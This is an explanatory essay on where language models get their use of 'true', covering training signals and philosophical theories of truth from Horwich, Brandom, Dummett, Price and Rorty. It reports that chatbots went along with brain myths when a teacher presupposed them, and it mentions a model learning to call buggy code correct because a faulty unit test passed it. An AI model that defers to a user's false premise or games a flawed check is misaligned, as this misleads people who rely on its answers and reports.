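# Where language models get their use of the word "true": community practice or training signals

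## What is being asked, and how a model learns to say "true"

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous quantity of human writing. When such models answer questions, they often use the words "true" and "false". People learn these words from other people, who object when somebody calls a falsehood true, while a model learns them through a process that adjusts billions of numbers. What gives the words their meaning when a model uses them, and what makes each use right or wrong? It might be the practice of the human speakers whose text the model learned from, the signals that shaped the model in training, or both.

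Many people believe the false statement "We only use 10 % of our brain." *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on this and nineteen other myths about the brain and learning. Asked whether each statement was true, with "correct", "incorrect" and "do not know" as the allowed replies, the chatbots got 26 to 27 per cent wrong. Most studies of people, many of them teachers, report 40 to 60 per cent. The chatbots then received each myth as a question from a teacher who took it for granted, such as one who wanted exercises to "unlock the other 90 %" of the students' brains. This time they left the myth unchallenged in 51 to 66 per cent of cases.

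Suppose a model says that the brain statement is false. It could be following what people say, since many writers have debunked the myth, or what raters rewarded during training. Its answer could also depend, by some route, on the facts about brains. For most statements all three agree, so the answer doesn't show which of them produced it. Even a model's answer about a myth doesn't always show this. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested four models on fifty psychological myths, including this one. The models accepted between 8 and 24 per cent, compared with 51 and 63 per cent in two sets of human results. Koopman and Zuccon could not say why. The training text may have contained more refutations than endorsements, but most developers don't disclose their training text.

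### The word, the concept and the property

Many philosophers hold that what is true or false is not a sentence but a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence says and what other words could say just as well. One reason is that the sentence "I am hungry" can be true when one person says it and false when another does. Another is that the English sentence about the brain and its German translation are different sentences, yet either both are true or both are false. Because they express the same proposition, a model that called the English sentence false and the German one true would be wrong about one of them.

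The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primitivist Theories of Truth* distinguishes three things that tend to be confused under the word "truth". Truth-terms are words or phrases such as "true" and "false". "Correct" and "wrong" are also truth-terms when someone applies them to a belief, which is why Richter and colleagues could ask whether a statement was true and accept "correct" as the reply. On one standard view, the concept of truth is something mental that a thinker uses in thoughts about truth, such as the hope that a forecast is true. The property of truth is what all true propositions have and all others lack.

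Training a model to call a statement true cannot give the statement the property of being true. If every person and every model called it true that people use only part of their brains, people would still use the rest. Models clearly use the word "true". It is much less clear whether they have the concept, and the answer depends on what having it requires. The usual starting point is a grasp of the truth schema, "the proposition that p is true if and only if p". The dispute is about the word in a model's output and what, if anything, connects it to the property.

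### Three training signals

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs for a given input. A training signal is any quantity that sets the direction of the change. Developers of current models use three kinds, usually in this order.

The first training signal is prediction error on text. Developers collect an internet-scale body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce that penalty. Training on trillions of words produces a base model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as a completion engine, good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions.

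This signal favours a model that reproduces how often each answer appears in the text, whether or not the answer is true. Suppose the question "Do we only use 10% of our brain?" appears a hundred times in indistinguishable contexts, followed by "yes" seventy times and "no" thirty times. A model that gives "yes" the probability q incurs an average penalty of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7 whether "yes" is right or wrong. This is what Millière and Buckner (2024) mean when they write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that models trained in this way have no intrinsic preference for truthful language. Real contexts do differ, so a good predictor will continue an advertisement for brain training differently from a neurology textbook.

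Learning to predict text can slightly favour truth when errors are random. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied frequencies would give the right solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59 per cent. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the right solution got 43.5 to 48.8 per cent across the four model sizes, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below half to the lengths of the solutions. One false rule of a different construction did lose slightly to the right solution. These are toy models doing algebra, so the results don't establish what a frontier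 model does with neuroscience. Still, a popular myth looks more like the consistent error than the random one, since people repeat it in much the same form.

Pretraining text is full of human judgements of truth. People write "that's a myth", "sadly true" or "false, see below", and the model has to predict those words like any others. These judgements are part of the text, not labels added by developers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in pretraining text have no "true/false" labels attached, and that the model sees only positive examples of fluent language. The penalty is calculated the same way whether a verdict comes from a neurologist or a crank. A paper of the same title by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) accordingly counts errors in the training text among the causes of errors in base models.

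Next comes post-training. It normally begins with more prediction, on example conversations that developers have chosen to show how an assistant should reply, and then moves to preference feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic method, in which developers start with a model that can follow questions, collect people's preferences, fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against the reward model. Usually, an annotator sees a question with two candidate answers and picks one (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The reward model is a second network that gives each answer a score r. Developers assume that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores give a 50 per cent chance and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 per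 cent. They train this network so that its scores best fit the recorded choices. Then they update the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with (*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, 2026).

Human judgements of truth enter here through the annotators. Developers may ask them to rank answers for honesty as well as for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a person who marks an answer down for repeating the brain myth is applying the word "false" much as they would in ordinary conversation. But the reward model receives only the choice, so the record is the same whether the annotator preferred an answer because it was accurate or because it sounded confident. Annotators can also be wrong. *Dispelling the Myth* (2017) found that training in education or neuroscience reduces belief in myths about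 the brain, but that around half or more of the people with such training still endorsed some of the most common ones, such as the one about learning styles. On balance the signal does seem to help, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers now also let other models do some of the ranking, in which case the human judgement comes indirectly, through whatever trained the ranking model.

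The newest signal is the verifiable reward, in which an automatic check replaces the annotator. The model writes a program that is run against unit tests, or a proof that a proof checker goes through line by line. Only outputs that pass earn a reward, and the update makes similar outputs more probable. Nobody judges the particular program or proof, but people have already written the tests, chosen the axioms, or translated a theorem into the checker's language.

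How far this frees the signal from human judgement depends on the subject. A unit test can't check the brain statement. An automatic check could only compare the model's answer with an answer key, and somebody would have had to write "false" in the key, presumably after reading neuroscientists. Much automatic grading works this way. The tests of model ability that Kalai and colleagues list include one where a software patch must pass unit tests, but several others compare the model's answer with a stored one. Some of those use a language model to decide whether they match, which sometimes lets a wrong answer through.

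### What caused the use and what makes it correct

All of this answers the causal question of why a model puts "true" where it does. Nobody disputes that the causes are the weights it got from training and the text in front of it. The second question is constitutive, and asks what fixes the meaning of the word there and what makes a use of it correct or mistaken. Philosophers call the study of such questions metasemantics, and there is no agreement on the answer.

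Explaining why a model calls a statement true does not settle what "true" means in its output. Suppose a model's annotators all believed the brain myth and rewarded the model for agreeing, so it now says the myth is true. Whether that answer is mistaken depends on what the word means. If it means what the English word means, the model has made a mistake. If it means something like "what my annotators approve of", the answer is correct and the English-speaking reader has misunderstood it. If the word has no meaning in the model's output, the answer can't be mistaken.

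A word also can't simply mean whatever causes its use, because an account of meaning has to allow for error. Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey illustrates this standard objection with a frog. A certain state in the frog's brain occurs when a fly goes past, and sometimes when a bee does. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees, and the frog would never be wrong. Likewise, if "true" meant "whatever training has led the model to call true", no model could ever misapply it. Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does.

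Once these questions are separated, community practice and training signals no longer look like rival answers. Human practice can shape a model's weights only through a training signal. The training text records people calling things true and taking it back, and the annotators and writers of answer keys belong to the same community. A signal can therefore transmit a practice to a model, much as hearing does to a child. It can also set its own standard, which will sometimes conflict with the community's. If a unit test has a bug and passes a faulty program, a model can learn to produce such programs and call them correct, while every programmer who looks at one says it is wrong. The disagreement is over which standard governs the model's use of the word in such cases.

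One possible answer is that community practice reaches the model through text, and that this is enough. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the Andromeda galaxy. People who have never perceived it can refer to it because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that models may inherit reference in much the same way. Their argument concerns words for things in the world, and it would still need to be shown that it applies to "true". Others who think text is enough rely less on inheritance and more on the relations between concepts, which text records in great detail. On this view, "true" would get its meaning from its links with "false", "believe", "know" and related words.

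Another answer is that models need correction as well as text, because using "true" as people do involves being answerable to others for it. On this view, preference feedback would matter as a crude form of that answerability. A further possibility is that training gives the model's internal states a function of their own. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that preference feedback can select states for their contribution to factually accurate answers, and a state with that function can fail to perform it, which makes error possible. This answer depends on what the training selected for, which may have been approval in the imagined case with the credulous annotators. These answers can also be combined. For example, text could supply the meaning and later training the reliability.

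Another possibility is that "true" means nothing in a model's output, even when it looks sensible to a reader. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that models trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because their training never connects words with the world. On the related question of understanding, about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

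Researchers can test part of this by experiment, and one of their main tools is the probe. While a model processes a sentence, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, its activations. To build a probe for truth, researchers feed the model many statements labelled true or false, record the activations, and train a simple classifier to recover the labels from them. If the probe also succeeds on new statements, the activations carry information that goes with the labels. Success does not show that the model uses that information. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. Even then, Millière and Buckner note, the experiment has found a state that drives behaviour, and researchers still need a theory of meaning to determine what the state is supposed to be about. This matters for truth because *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings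 in Language Models* (2025) describes the simple notion of "truth" that models encode as consistency with most of the examples in the training data. A myth that most of the text repeats would be consistent in this sense but still false.

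## What competence with "true" consists in

Philosophers disagree about what "true" means in English, though it does not mean agreement with most of the training text. Their accounts differ in how much a learner would have to grasp. Traditional accounts hold that truth has a nature, such as correspondence to the facts, membership of a coherent system of beliefs, or acceptability at the ideal end of inquiry. Deflationists hold that it has no such nature, and that the truth schema and the generalising it allows are all there is to the concept. A learner needs to grasp less on the deflationist account, because the traditional accounts accept the schema and add to it. A model that fell short on the deflationist account would therefore fall short on the others too.

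### The schema and the disposition to accept it

Replacing "p" with a sentence in the schema "the proposition that p is true if and only if p" gives an instance, such as "the proposition that the gate was shut is true if and only if the gate was shut." Hardly anyone disputes such instances. Deflationists add that these instances leave out nothing important about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) illustrates the idea with two truths, that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the Earth revolves around the Sun. Venezuela's political history explains why the first is true, and the physics of the solar system explains why the second is true. Deflationists think no further explanation covers both in the way that common descent explains why cats and whales are both mammals.

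The best-known version is the minimalism Horwich (1998) defends in *Truth*. The theory consists of the instances of the schema, with a few exceptions, and nobody can write it down because there are infinitely many of them. Horwich describes what a person who knows the word "true" does with it, rather than giving a synonym, as one could give "unmarried man" for "bachelor". On his account, such a person is inclined to accept instances of the schema, and this inclination explains everything else the person does with the word. Horwich compares this to the idea that people's conception of number comes from a disposition to accept the infinitely many axioms of arithmetic.

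The requirement that the inclination explain the other uses matters a great deal for language models. Someone who had memorised a huge phrase book of sentences containing "true", including many instances of the schema, might say all the right things without any single disposition producing them. This person would not know what to say when a conversation went beyond the book. Horwich's test is whether supposing that the schema governs someone's use of "true" explains the inferences they draw and, in general, why they use the word as they do.

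### Why the word is useful

In a sentence like "it is true that the gate was shut", the word "true" adds almost nothing to "the gate was shut". People need the word when they want to accept or reject a claim that they can't state. In Horwich's example, Oscar is a good judge of food and has just said something about eels that a friend didn't catch. The friend can't reasonably conclude that eels are good, because Oscar might have said the opposite. But the friend can believe that what Oscar said is true before finding out what it was.

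The same goes for claims too numerous to list. A juror who trusts a witness can say "Everything the witness said is true" instead of going claim by claim ("if the witness said the gate was shut, then the gate was shut", and so on). Without "true", the short form would be "for every p, if the witness said that p, then p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that ordinary English has no way to say this, because a word like "it" can stand in for the name of a thing but not for a whole sentence. The version with "true" avoids the problem because it is about propositions, which are things that "everything" can cover.

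The schema then lets the juror get back from talk about propositions to talk about the gate:

1. Everything the witness said is true.
2. The witness said that the gate was shut.
3. So the proposition that the gate was shut is true. (From 1 and 2.)
4. The proposition that the gate was shut is true if and only if the gate was shut. (An instance of the schema.)
5. So the gate was shut. (From 3 and 4.)

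Only at line 4 does the juror rely on anything specific to truth. The reasoning also works in reverse. If a photograph shows the gate open, then what the witness said about it isn't true, and the juror has to give up line 1 even without hearing the rest of the testimony.

Horwich argues that the schema can explain why true beliefs help people get what they want, so their usefulness doesn't show that truth is anything more. In his example, Bill wants a beer and believes that if he nods he will have one, so he nods. If his belief is true, it follows by the schema that if he nods he will have a beer. He has nodded, so he gets one. The explanation uses psychology to link Bill's desire and belief to his nodding, but it requires no assumption about truth beyond the schema. If Horwich is right that such explanations generalise, a learner can understand why true beliefs are useful by combining the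 schema with what it knows about other things.

### Taking up what somebody else said

Brandom's *Pragmatism, Phenomenalism, and Truth Talk* (1987) starts from what people do when they call something true. Anyone who asserts that it is true that p also asserts that p, and vice versa. On Brandom's reading, the early pragmatists explained this by treating "that's true" as an endorsement instead of a description. To call a claim true is to commit oneself to relying on it. For example, someone who wants to stay dry ought to act differently if they take it to be true that it is raining.

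But endorsement can't fully explain the use of "true". A juror who says "if that's true, the dog got out some other way" hasn't endorsed the witness's claim that the gate was shut. Brandom traces a series of improvements on the pragmatists' idea that ends with the prosentential theory, on which "that is true" works like a pronoun. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prosentential Theory of Truth* explains that "he" can replace "James" in a sentence about James going to the supermarket, and "that is true" can likewise replace a whole sentence that somebody has already used. After the witness has spoken, "that is true" has the content of "the gate was shut". The juror can assert this content or, by putting "if" in front, merely suppose it.

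Horwich disagrees with part of this, since minimalism treats "true" as an ordinary predicate and truth as a property, though one without a hidden structure for science or philosophy to uncover. The disagreement makes little difference to what a learner must be able to do, because both accounts let the learner draw a conclusion about the gate from the testimony. But the comparison with pronouns shows that a competent speaker has to take up the proposition and not the words. If a friend says "I am hungry" and someone answers "that's true", the answer is about the friend's hunger. On Brandom's account, calling something true is also an act of commitment, and whether a model can commit itself to anything depends on whether it can take part in the social practice of tracking who has committed themselves to what.

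### The liar paradox

The schema can't hold without exception, as a version of the liar paradox shows. Suppose the only sentence on a blackboard is "the proposition written on this blackboard is not true". The schema then implies that the proposition on the blackboard is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction.

Horwich considers four ways to avoid the contradiction. One is to give up a basic law of logic, which seems too drastic. Another is to forbid applying "true" to any proposition that involves truth, which would rule out many harmless remarks, such as "it's true that not everything the witness said is true". A third is to deny that the sentence on the blackboard expresses a proposition. But someone in the corridor could believe that the proposition on the blackboard is not true before finding out what is written there, and what a person believes is a proposition.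 So Horwich chooses the fourth, which is to exclude some instances from the theory. The excluded set should be simple to describe and as small as possible while still preventing contradictions.

Horwich leaves it to logicians to work out which instances of the schema to exclude. Excluding them weakens the theory a little, because "everything he says is true" no longer guarantees each of his claims if some are paradoxical. Ordinary speakers have no rule for picking out the bad instances, so we can't fairly demand one of a learner. Speakers accept the schema almost everywhere and get stuck on a few odd sentences, and a model that did the same would be no less competent with "true" than they are.

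### Whether a system trained on text could qualify

If this is all that competence with "true" requires, a system trained only on text might have it. The account requires a certain pattern of acceptance, not eyes, hands or a body, and the judgements of truth in the training text display that pattern.

One complication is that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, so we have to decide what counts as accepting a sentence. Producing it once is surely not enough. A better candidate is producing it steadily, across different ways of asking, and relying on it in further reasoning. Another complication is that, according to Horwich, anyone who accepts instances of the schema must already be able to grasp propositions. Someone who knows no English could learn to recite "the proposition that the gate was shut is true if and only if the gate was shut" without accepting it. The deflationist account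 therefore requires very little understanding of truth itself, but it does assume an understanding of gates, or whatever else the claims are about. Horwich leaves open what propositions are. They could be abstract meanings, combinations of objects and properties, or even certain sets of sentences.

Two recent arguments deny that models qualify, and both turn on this last assumption.

### The argument that models never leave quoted text

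*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that models cannot disquote, meaning that they cannot go from mentioning a sentence to using it. The logician Alfred Tarski's example, "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", first mentions the sentence about snow, in quotation marks, and then uses it without them.

Floridi and colleagues argue that disquoting means using a sentence to make a claim about the world and assessing that claim, directly or indirectly, against how things are. They hold that this requires contact with the world, which people have through perception, action, and belonging to a community whose members must answer for their claims. Models, they argue, have no such contact. In their diagram of how a question gets its answer, an arrow marked "experience" connects people to the world. The model's route goes from the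 prompt, through the trained weights, to a string of tokens, which the user then interprets as a proposition. They conclude that a model works entirely inside a "quoted environment" and only re-quotes, combining quoted material in new ways.

A deflationist can reject the premise about what disquoting involves. The juror reasons from the testimony to a conclusion about the gate without ever looking at the gate. The last step requires only understanding the sentence "the gate was shut" and accepting the instance of the schema. Floridi and colleagues bring in comparison with the world because they assume, for simplicity, a correspondence theory of truth, but the deflationist doesn't think someone must grasp correspondence to use the word "true".

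The premise about contact is more serious. If sentences in a model's output mean nothing until a user interprets them, a deflationist has to agree that the model only prints instances of the schema and does not accept them. But then the problem applies to "gate" and "shut" as much as to "true". The diagram cannot show that the premise is right, because Floridi and colleagues assigned the interpreting to the user when they drew it.

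Floridi and colleagues do defend the premise separately. They answer the view that relations between concepts are enough for meaning by arguing that, in people, these relations themselves rest on bodily experience and social practice. They answer the point that newer models process images and control robots by arguing that a camera's pixels and a robot's sensor readings are still representations and not the world. This second answer seems to apply to people too, since light that falls on a retina also reaches the brain only as signals. Floridi and colleagues say the human case is different because people experience the world, whereas models merely process data about it. They may be right, but nothing in the schema gives a deflationist a reason to think that using "true" requires experience.

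A deflationist might still agree with them about some words. Horwich combines minimalism with the view that a word's meaning lies in its use, and points out that people learn to say "that's red" when something red is in front of them. If responding to red things is part of meaning red by "red", a system that has only had text doesn't mean it, and can't properly accept instances of the schema that are about red things. It might still accept instances about numbers. The use of "true" doesn't seem to involve a similar response to the world, since true propositions don't share a look.

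### The argument that models have no propositions

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, looks instead at what models represent internally. Mácha argues that truth and falsity belong to propositions, while models represent meaning at the level of tokens. To represent truth, a system must be able to represent the things that are true. Mácha concludes that because models can't represent propositions, they produce fluent falsehoods, and the notion of truth plays no part in what they do.

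Much depends on what counts as representing a proposition. Mácha requires a separate unit that can recombine with others and can be true or false, and sets three conditions on it:

- It has a definite value, such as true, false or a probability of being true.
- Engineers can find it and change it independently of other units.
- Training, design or a deliberate addition of knowledge links it to a state of affairs that someone can verify, or to a reliable substitute such as a curated database.

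Current models do badly on independence. In one experiment that Mácha cites, a model gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia", and researchers corrected it to answer "Windhoek". After the correction, the model was less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia.

Deflationists like Horwich agree that propositions are what is true or false, and that a user of "true" has to grasp them, but they don't have to accept the three conditions. Horwich's account requires that a speaker can grasp the proposition that the gate was shut, but doesn't specify how the speaker stores it. We don't conclude that people have no propositions to call true just because nobody can alter one belief in a human brain and be sure of leaving the others alone. A deflationist would also reject the condition about verification, because the schema applies equally to propositions that nobody can check. For instance, there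 may be infinitely many stars even if nobody could ever find out.

Mácha also concedes that models represent simple propositions, with each one spread over a vast number of vectors, so the complaint is about how the propositions are stored. It may be a good complaint, since storing facts separately could well make models easier to correct and less prone to error, which is Mácha's main concern. But a person can know what "true" means and still have a bad memory for capitals, so errors about facts need not show a failure to understand the word.

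Mácha has one more argument, which doesn't depend on storage. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that we can interpret a speaker as having beliefs only if we can take most of those beliefs to be true. Mácha argues that models say too many false things to pass this test. A deflationist could accept Davidson's principle, but the claim about models looks doubtful. The chatbots that Richter and colleagues tested judged most of the popular myths correctly, and myths are a hard case because researchers pick ones that many people believe.

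So neither argument shows that a deflationist must refuse to credit models with competence. But Mácha is right that someone who understands "true" applies it to what people say rather than to the words they use, and behaviour can show whether someone does this.

### What a competent user will do

Because one disposition is supposed to explain all of a person's uses of "true", a single success shows very little. A model may have met "it is true that Paris is the capital of France" thousands of times. Better evidence would be a whole pattern of use that also holds for sentences the training text is unlikely to contain. On the deflationist account, a competent user of "true" will:

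- give the same verdict, with the same confidence, on "the gate was shut" and "it is true that the gate was shut", and the opposite verdict on "it is false that the gate was shut";
- do this for unfamiliar claims as well, including claims that use a word somebody has only just introduced;
- keep to the verdict when the same proposition comes in other words or another language;
- infer that the gate was shut from "everything the witness said is true" and a report of what the witness said, and give up "everything the witness said is true" on learning that the gate was open;
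- work out what "that's true" refers to, so that agreeing with somebody who says "I am hungry" is a claim about that person's hunger;
- reason from "if that's true" without treating the claim as established;
- stop calling a statement true on changing its mind about the matter itself, and not merely because somebody objects to the word;
- distinguish "true" from "widely believed", "well supported" and "what the witness is sure of", and allow that some truths may never come to light;
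- recognise that the liar sentence has no consistent truth value, without taking every circular set of statements for a paradox. The four open models that Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested had trouble with this. They wrongly called consistent circular sets contradictory 31 percentage points more often than they did matching sets without the circle.

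## Truth as a standard that speakers hold one another to

Deflationists require little more of a competent user of "true" than that they accept the right sentences and draw the right inferences from them. Some philosophers argue that a speaker could do this and still lack the concept of truth, because they might not know that there is anything wrong with saying what is false.

### Winning and trying to win

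In the essay "Truth" (1959), the British philosopher Michael Dummett compares truth with winning a board game. We could describe a game by giving the starting position and the permitted moves, and sorting the final positions into two groups labelled "win" and "lose". Someone who had never come across winning could learn from this description to sort the positions perfectly and still not know that players try to reach the ones labelled "win". Dummett imagines a variant of chess in which each player tries to get checkmated. It would be an entirely different game from ordinary chess, although the same description of the moves and final positions would fit both.

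Dummett concludes that the concept of winning includes the fact that players play to win, and that the concept of truth likewise includes the fact that speakers aim to make true statements. The truth schema seems to leave out this aim. It classes the proposition that the gate was shut as true if the gate was shut, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer asserting true propositions. Testing a model with a true-or-false quiz has the same limitation, since the model could sort statements into two groups without treating either group as the one to assert.

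Speakers sometimes lie, so the aim of speaking truly must belong to the practice of making statements rather than to each speaker on each occasion. Similarly, a chess player who takes a bribe to lose is still playing a game in which the point is to win. The philosopher Huw Price offers an account of how a practice can have an aim, based on what speakers criticise each other for.

### Price's three norms

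Price published the account in "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003), a reply to the American pragmatist Richard Rorty. Price (2026) recalls presenting the original version in 1999, at a workshop with Rorty. Rorty held that a distinction that makes no difference in practice should make none in philosophy, and he applied this to the distinction between true and justified beliefs. Knowles (2026) explains in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism* that Rorty accepted that a justified belief may not be true. But people can check whether a belief is true only by looking for reasons to hold it. Someone trying to believe only what is true will therefore act exactly like someone trying to believe only what is justified, so Rorty concluded that truth is not a separate goal of inquiry.

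Price accepts the pragmatist principle and argues that truth does make a practical difference. The difference appears in how people respond to each other. Price distinguishes three norms that an assertion can break, each of which gives other people at least an initial reason to object:

- The sincerity norm: it is incorrect to assert that p if you don't believe that p.
- The justification norm: it is incorrect to assert that p if you don't have adequate grounds for believing that p.
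- The truth norm, which Price calls the third norm: it is incorrect to assert that p if it is not the case that p.

A witness who says the gate was shut while believing it was open breaks the sincerity norm. One who says it was shut and believes it, but never looked, breaks the justification norm. A third witness looked carefully from the road, saw what appeared to be a shut gate, and said it was shut, but the latch hadn't caught and the gate was slightly open. This witness was honest and had good grounds, so they broke only the truth norm. Nobody needs to blame them or think them careless, but what they said was wrong and they ought to take it back.

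### Speakers who have only two of the norms

Price imagines a community without the truth norm to show what the norm contributes. Its members, the Mo'ans (short for "merely opinionated asserters"), criticise each other only for insincerity and for lacking grounds. If one Mo'an says the gate was shut and another says it was open, and both are sincere and have grounds, neither finds fault with the other, just as two diners don't when they order different dishes.

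The Mo'ans can still take account of each other's opinions. A Mo'an looking for a lost dog could treat a neighbour's claim about the gate as evidence, like a thermometer reading. This gives the Mo'an a reason to reconsider their own opinion, but no reason to correct the neighbour's.

Nothing stops the Mo'ans from having a word that obeys the truth schema, either. They could say "everything the witness said is true" and draw the right conclusion about the gate. They could also say "that's not true" to somebody who claims that the gate was open, but this would only be another way of saying that it wasn't open. It would not be a criticism. If Price is right, the Mo'ans could satisfy the deflationist's requirements and still lack something that ordinary speakers have. The argument goes as follows:

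1. A community could have the sincerity and justification norms without the truth norm.
2. In that community, two people who sincerely disagree, each with adequate grounds, have broken no norm, so neither has a reason to criticise the other.
3. When ordinary speakers disagree in this way, each normally takes the other to be at fault, simply for asserting something incompatible with what they themselves believe.
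4. So ordinary speakers have a further norm, on which it is incorrect to assert that p if it is not the case that p.
5. This norm gives people who disagree a reason to argue, and by arguing they tend to improve what they collectively believe.
6. So the truth norm makes a difference in practice, and this difference explains why a community would have words such as "true" and "false", which its members use to invoke the norm.

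The "friction" in Price's title is this effect of the norm, which brings differing opinions into conflict where they would otherwise simply coexist. In a later reply to the philosopher Crispin Wright, Price calls it the "coordinative role of the truth norm" and describes the resulting view of truth as expressivist. An expressivist explains a word by what speakers do with it rather than by what it stands for. Price therefore agrees with deflationists that truth has no hidden nature, but thinks they are wrong to assume that the word can have no important function beyond generalising.

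The truth norm has exceptions. If one person thinks strawberry ice cream is the best and another prefers chocolate, most people would say that neither is mistaken. Philosophers call this a no-fault disagreement. Price regards the truth norm as a default that people waive for some subjects, and takes these exceptions as further evidence for it. If people had only the sincerity and justification norms, they would treat every sincere and well-grounded disagreement as no-fault, not just those about subjects like ice cream.

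### Whether the norm follows from the schema

A minimalist such as Horwich can agree that people follow the truth norm but deny that it adds anything to the meaning of "true". Kolbel's *Faultless disagreement* examines an argument that shows how this defence might go. Suppose Ann believes that the gate was shut and Ben believes that it was not. By the schema, Ben's belief is not true if the gate was shut, and Ann's is not true if it was not. Either way, one of them believes something that is not true and has therefore made a mistake. Since the argument doesn't depend on the example, it seems to follow that somebody is at fault in every disagreement.

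A Mo'an could accept all of this up to the last step. The schema implies that one of the two beliefs is untrue, but another premise must connect being untrue with being a mistake. Horwich can get this premise from the value of true beliefs: people who have them tend to get what they want, as in the example of Bill and the beer, so there is good reason to avoid false ones. Horwich can add that the norm is really about particular claims rather than truth. On this reading, people shouldn't say that the gate was shut unless it was shut, or that the dog got out unless it got out, and so on for every other claim. The word "true" makes it possible to state all of these at once, which is the generalising use that minimalism already gives it. Price's own formulation of the truth norm doesn't need the word "true" either.

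But Horwich's account of why true beliefs are valuable gives people a reason to care only about their own beliefs. If a true belief gets Bill a beer, a stranger at the next table still has no reason to care whether Bill's belief is true. The Mo'ans also want beer and would also do better with true beliefs, yet they don't correct each other. To explain why people do, Horwich could point out that they rely on what others tell them, so one person's false belief can harm someone else. This seems right, but it bases the explanation on what people need from each other, which is close to where Price began.

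Matters of taste also pose a problem for this defence. If the norm follows from the schema and a general rule against untrue beliefs, it should also apply to opinions about which ice cream is best. Horwich could deny that someone who calls chocolate the best contradicts anyone else, or he could limit the rule to subjects on which false beliefs do some harm. Price doesn't have to do either, because on his view the norm consists in people's own habits of criticism, so they can waive it.

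Horwich and Price would differ in how they describe a language model that accepted the schema but let every conflict of opinion pass. If Horwich is right, the model would mean by "true" what English speakers mean and would merely be a poor participant in conversation. If Price is right, it would have only the Mo'an word. In Price's favor, English speakers who say "that's false" expect the other person to defend the claim or give it up, and a speaker who never expected this would surely puzzle them. In Horwich's favor, the same speaker would still draw all the right conclusions from "everything the witness said is true". I doubt the examples alone can decide between these descriptions, since both philosophers can agree on everything the speaker does.

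### Rorty's objection that cooperation does the work

Rorty answered Price in a letter, and the two published their exchange in 2010. Rorty first suggested that people find fault with each other's opinions when they need to act together. If a country's decision to send weapons to Ukraine depends on some disputed claim, its citizens will argue about that claim. They won't argue about the best flavour of ice cream unless the manufacturers announce that they will make only one. On this view, the need to cooperate explains why people argue about some things and not others, and there is no further norm of truth to explain.

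Price replied that whether a question matters for cooperation doesn't determine whether people treat a disagreement about it as one in which somebody is mistaken. Philosophers argue at length about questions that don't affect any joint action, and each thinks the others are wrong. People also disagree about which questions matter for cooperation, and they think somebody is mistaken about that too.

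Rorty then questioned whether the Mo'ans are even possible. Following Wittgenstein, Davidson and Brandom, he held that justification is social from the start. On this view, what counts as adequate grounds depends on what other people will accept, so there could not be a community in which each speaker had a purely personal standard and nobody challenged anyone else's. Price welcomed the point because, he argued, if we can hardly make sense of speakers without the truth norm, that shows how central the norm is to everything we recognise as assertion. Rorty thought that many small, "retail" norms for coordinating "the noises we make" would be enough, but Price doubted that people who followed only those norms would be asserting anything.

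A whole community can also be wrong about a claim that meets its shared standard of justification. Many nineteenth-century doctors blamed cholera on bad air, and by the standards of their profession they had grounds for it. We now say that they were wrong, not just that they lacked the evidence we have, and their critics said so at the time. If "true" meant "justified by our community's standards", those critics would have contradicted themselves by calling the accepted theory false.

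### The debate since then

Rorty's defenders Michael Bacon and David Macarthur argue that he could explain such critics without a separate norm of truth. Macarthur points out that Rorty's notion of justification is dynamic, so a person who meets the community's current standards still comes under pressure to change their mind when better information or methods appear. Bacon quotes Rorty's remark that many intellectual revolutions begin with people making unwarranted assertions. If Bacon and Macarthur are right, Price and Rorty disagree about very little.

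Knowles objects that this defence doesn't address no-fault disagreements, which Rorty's own first reply took seriously, and that it relies on a view Rorty reached only after criticism from the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg. Ramberg drew on Davidson's idea of triangulation, that two speakers can understand each other only by responding to a world they share. In reply, Rorty conceded in 2000 that speakers can get particular things right, such as snow or tables, and that this is more than a causal relation between words and things. Anyone who concedes this can easily say what is wrong with a false assertion, since it fails to get things right. Knowles argues that Rorty seems to have written the letters to Price largely from his earlier view, and that it isn't clear the concession was wise.

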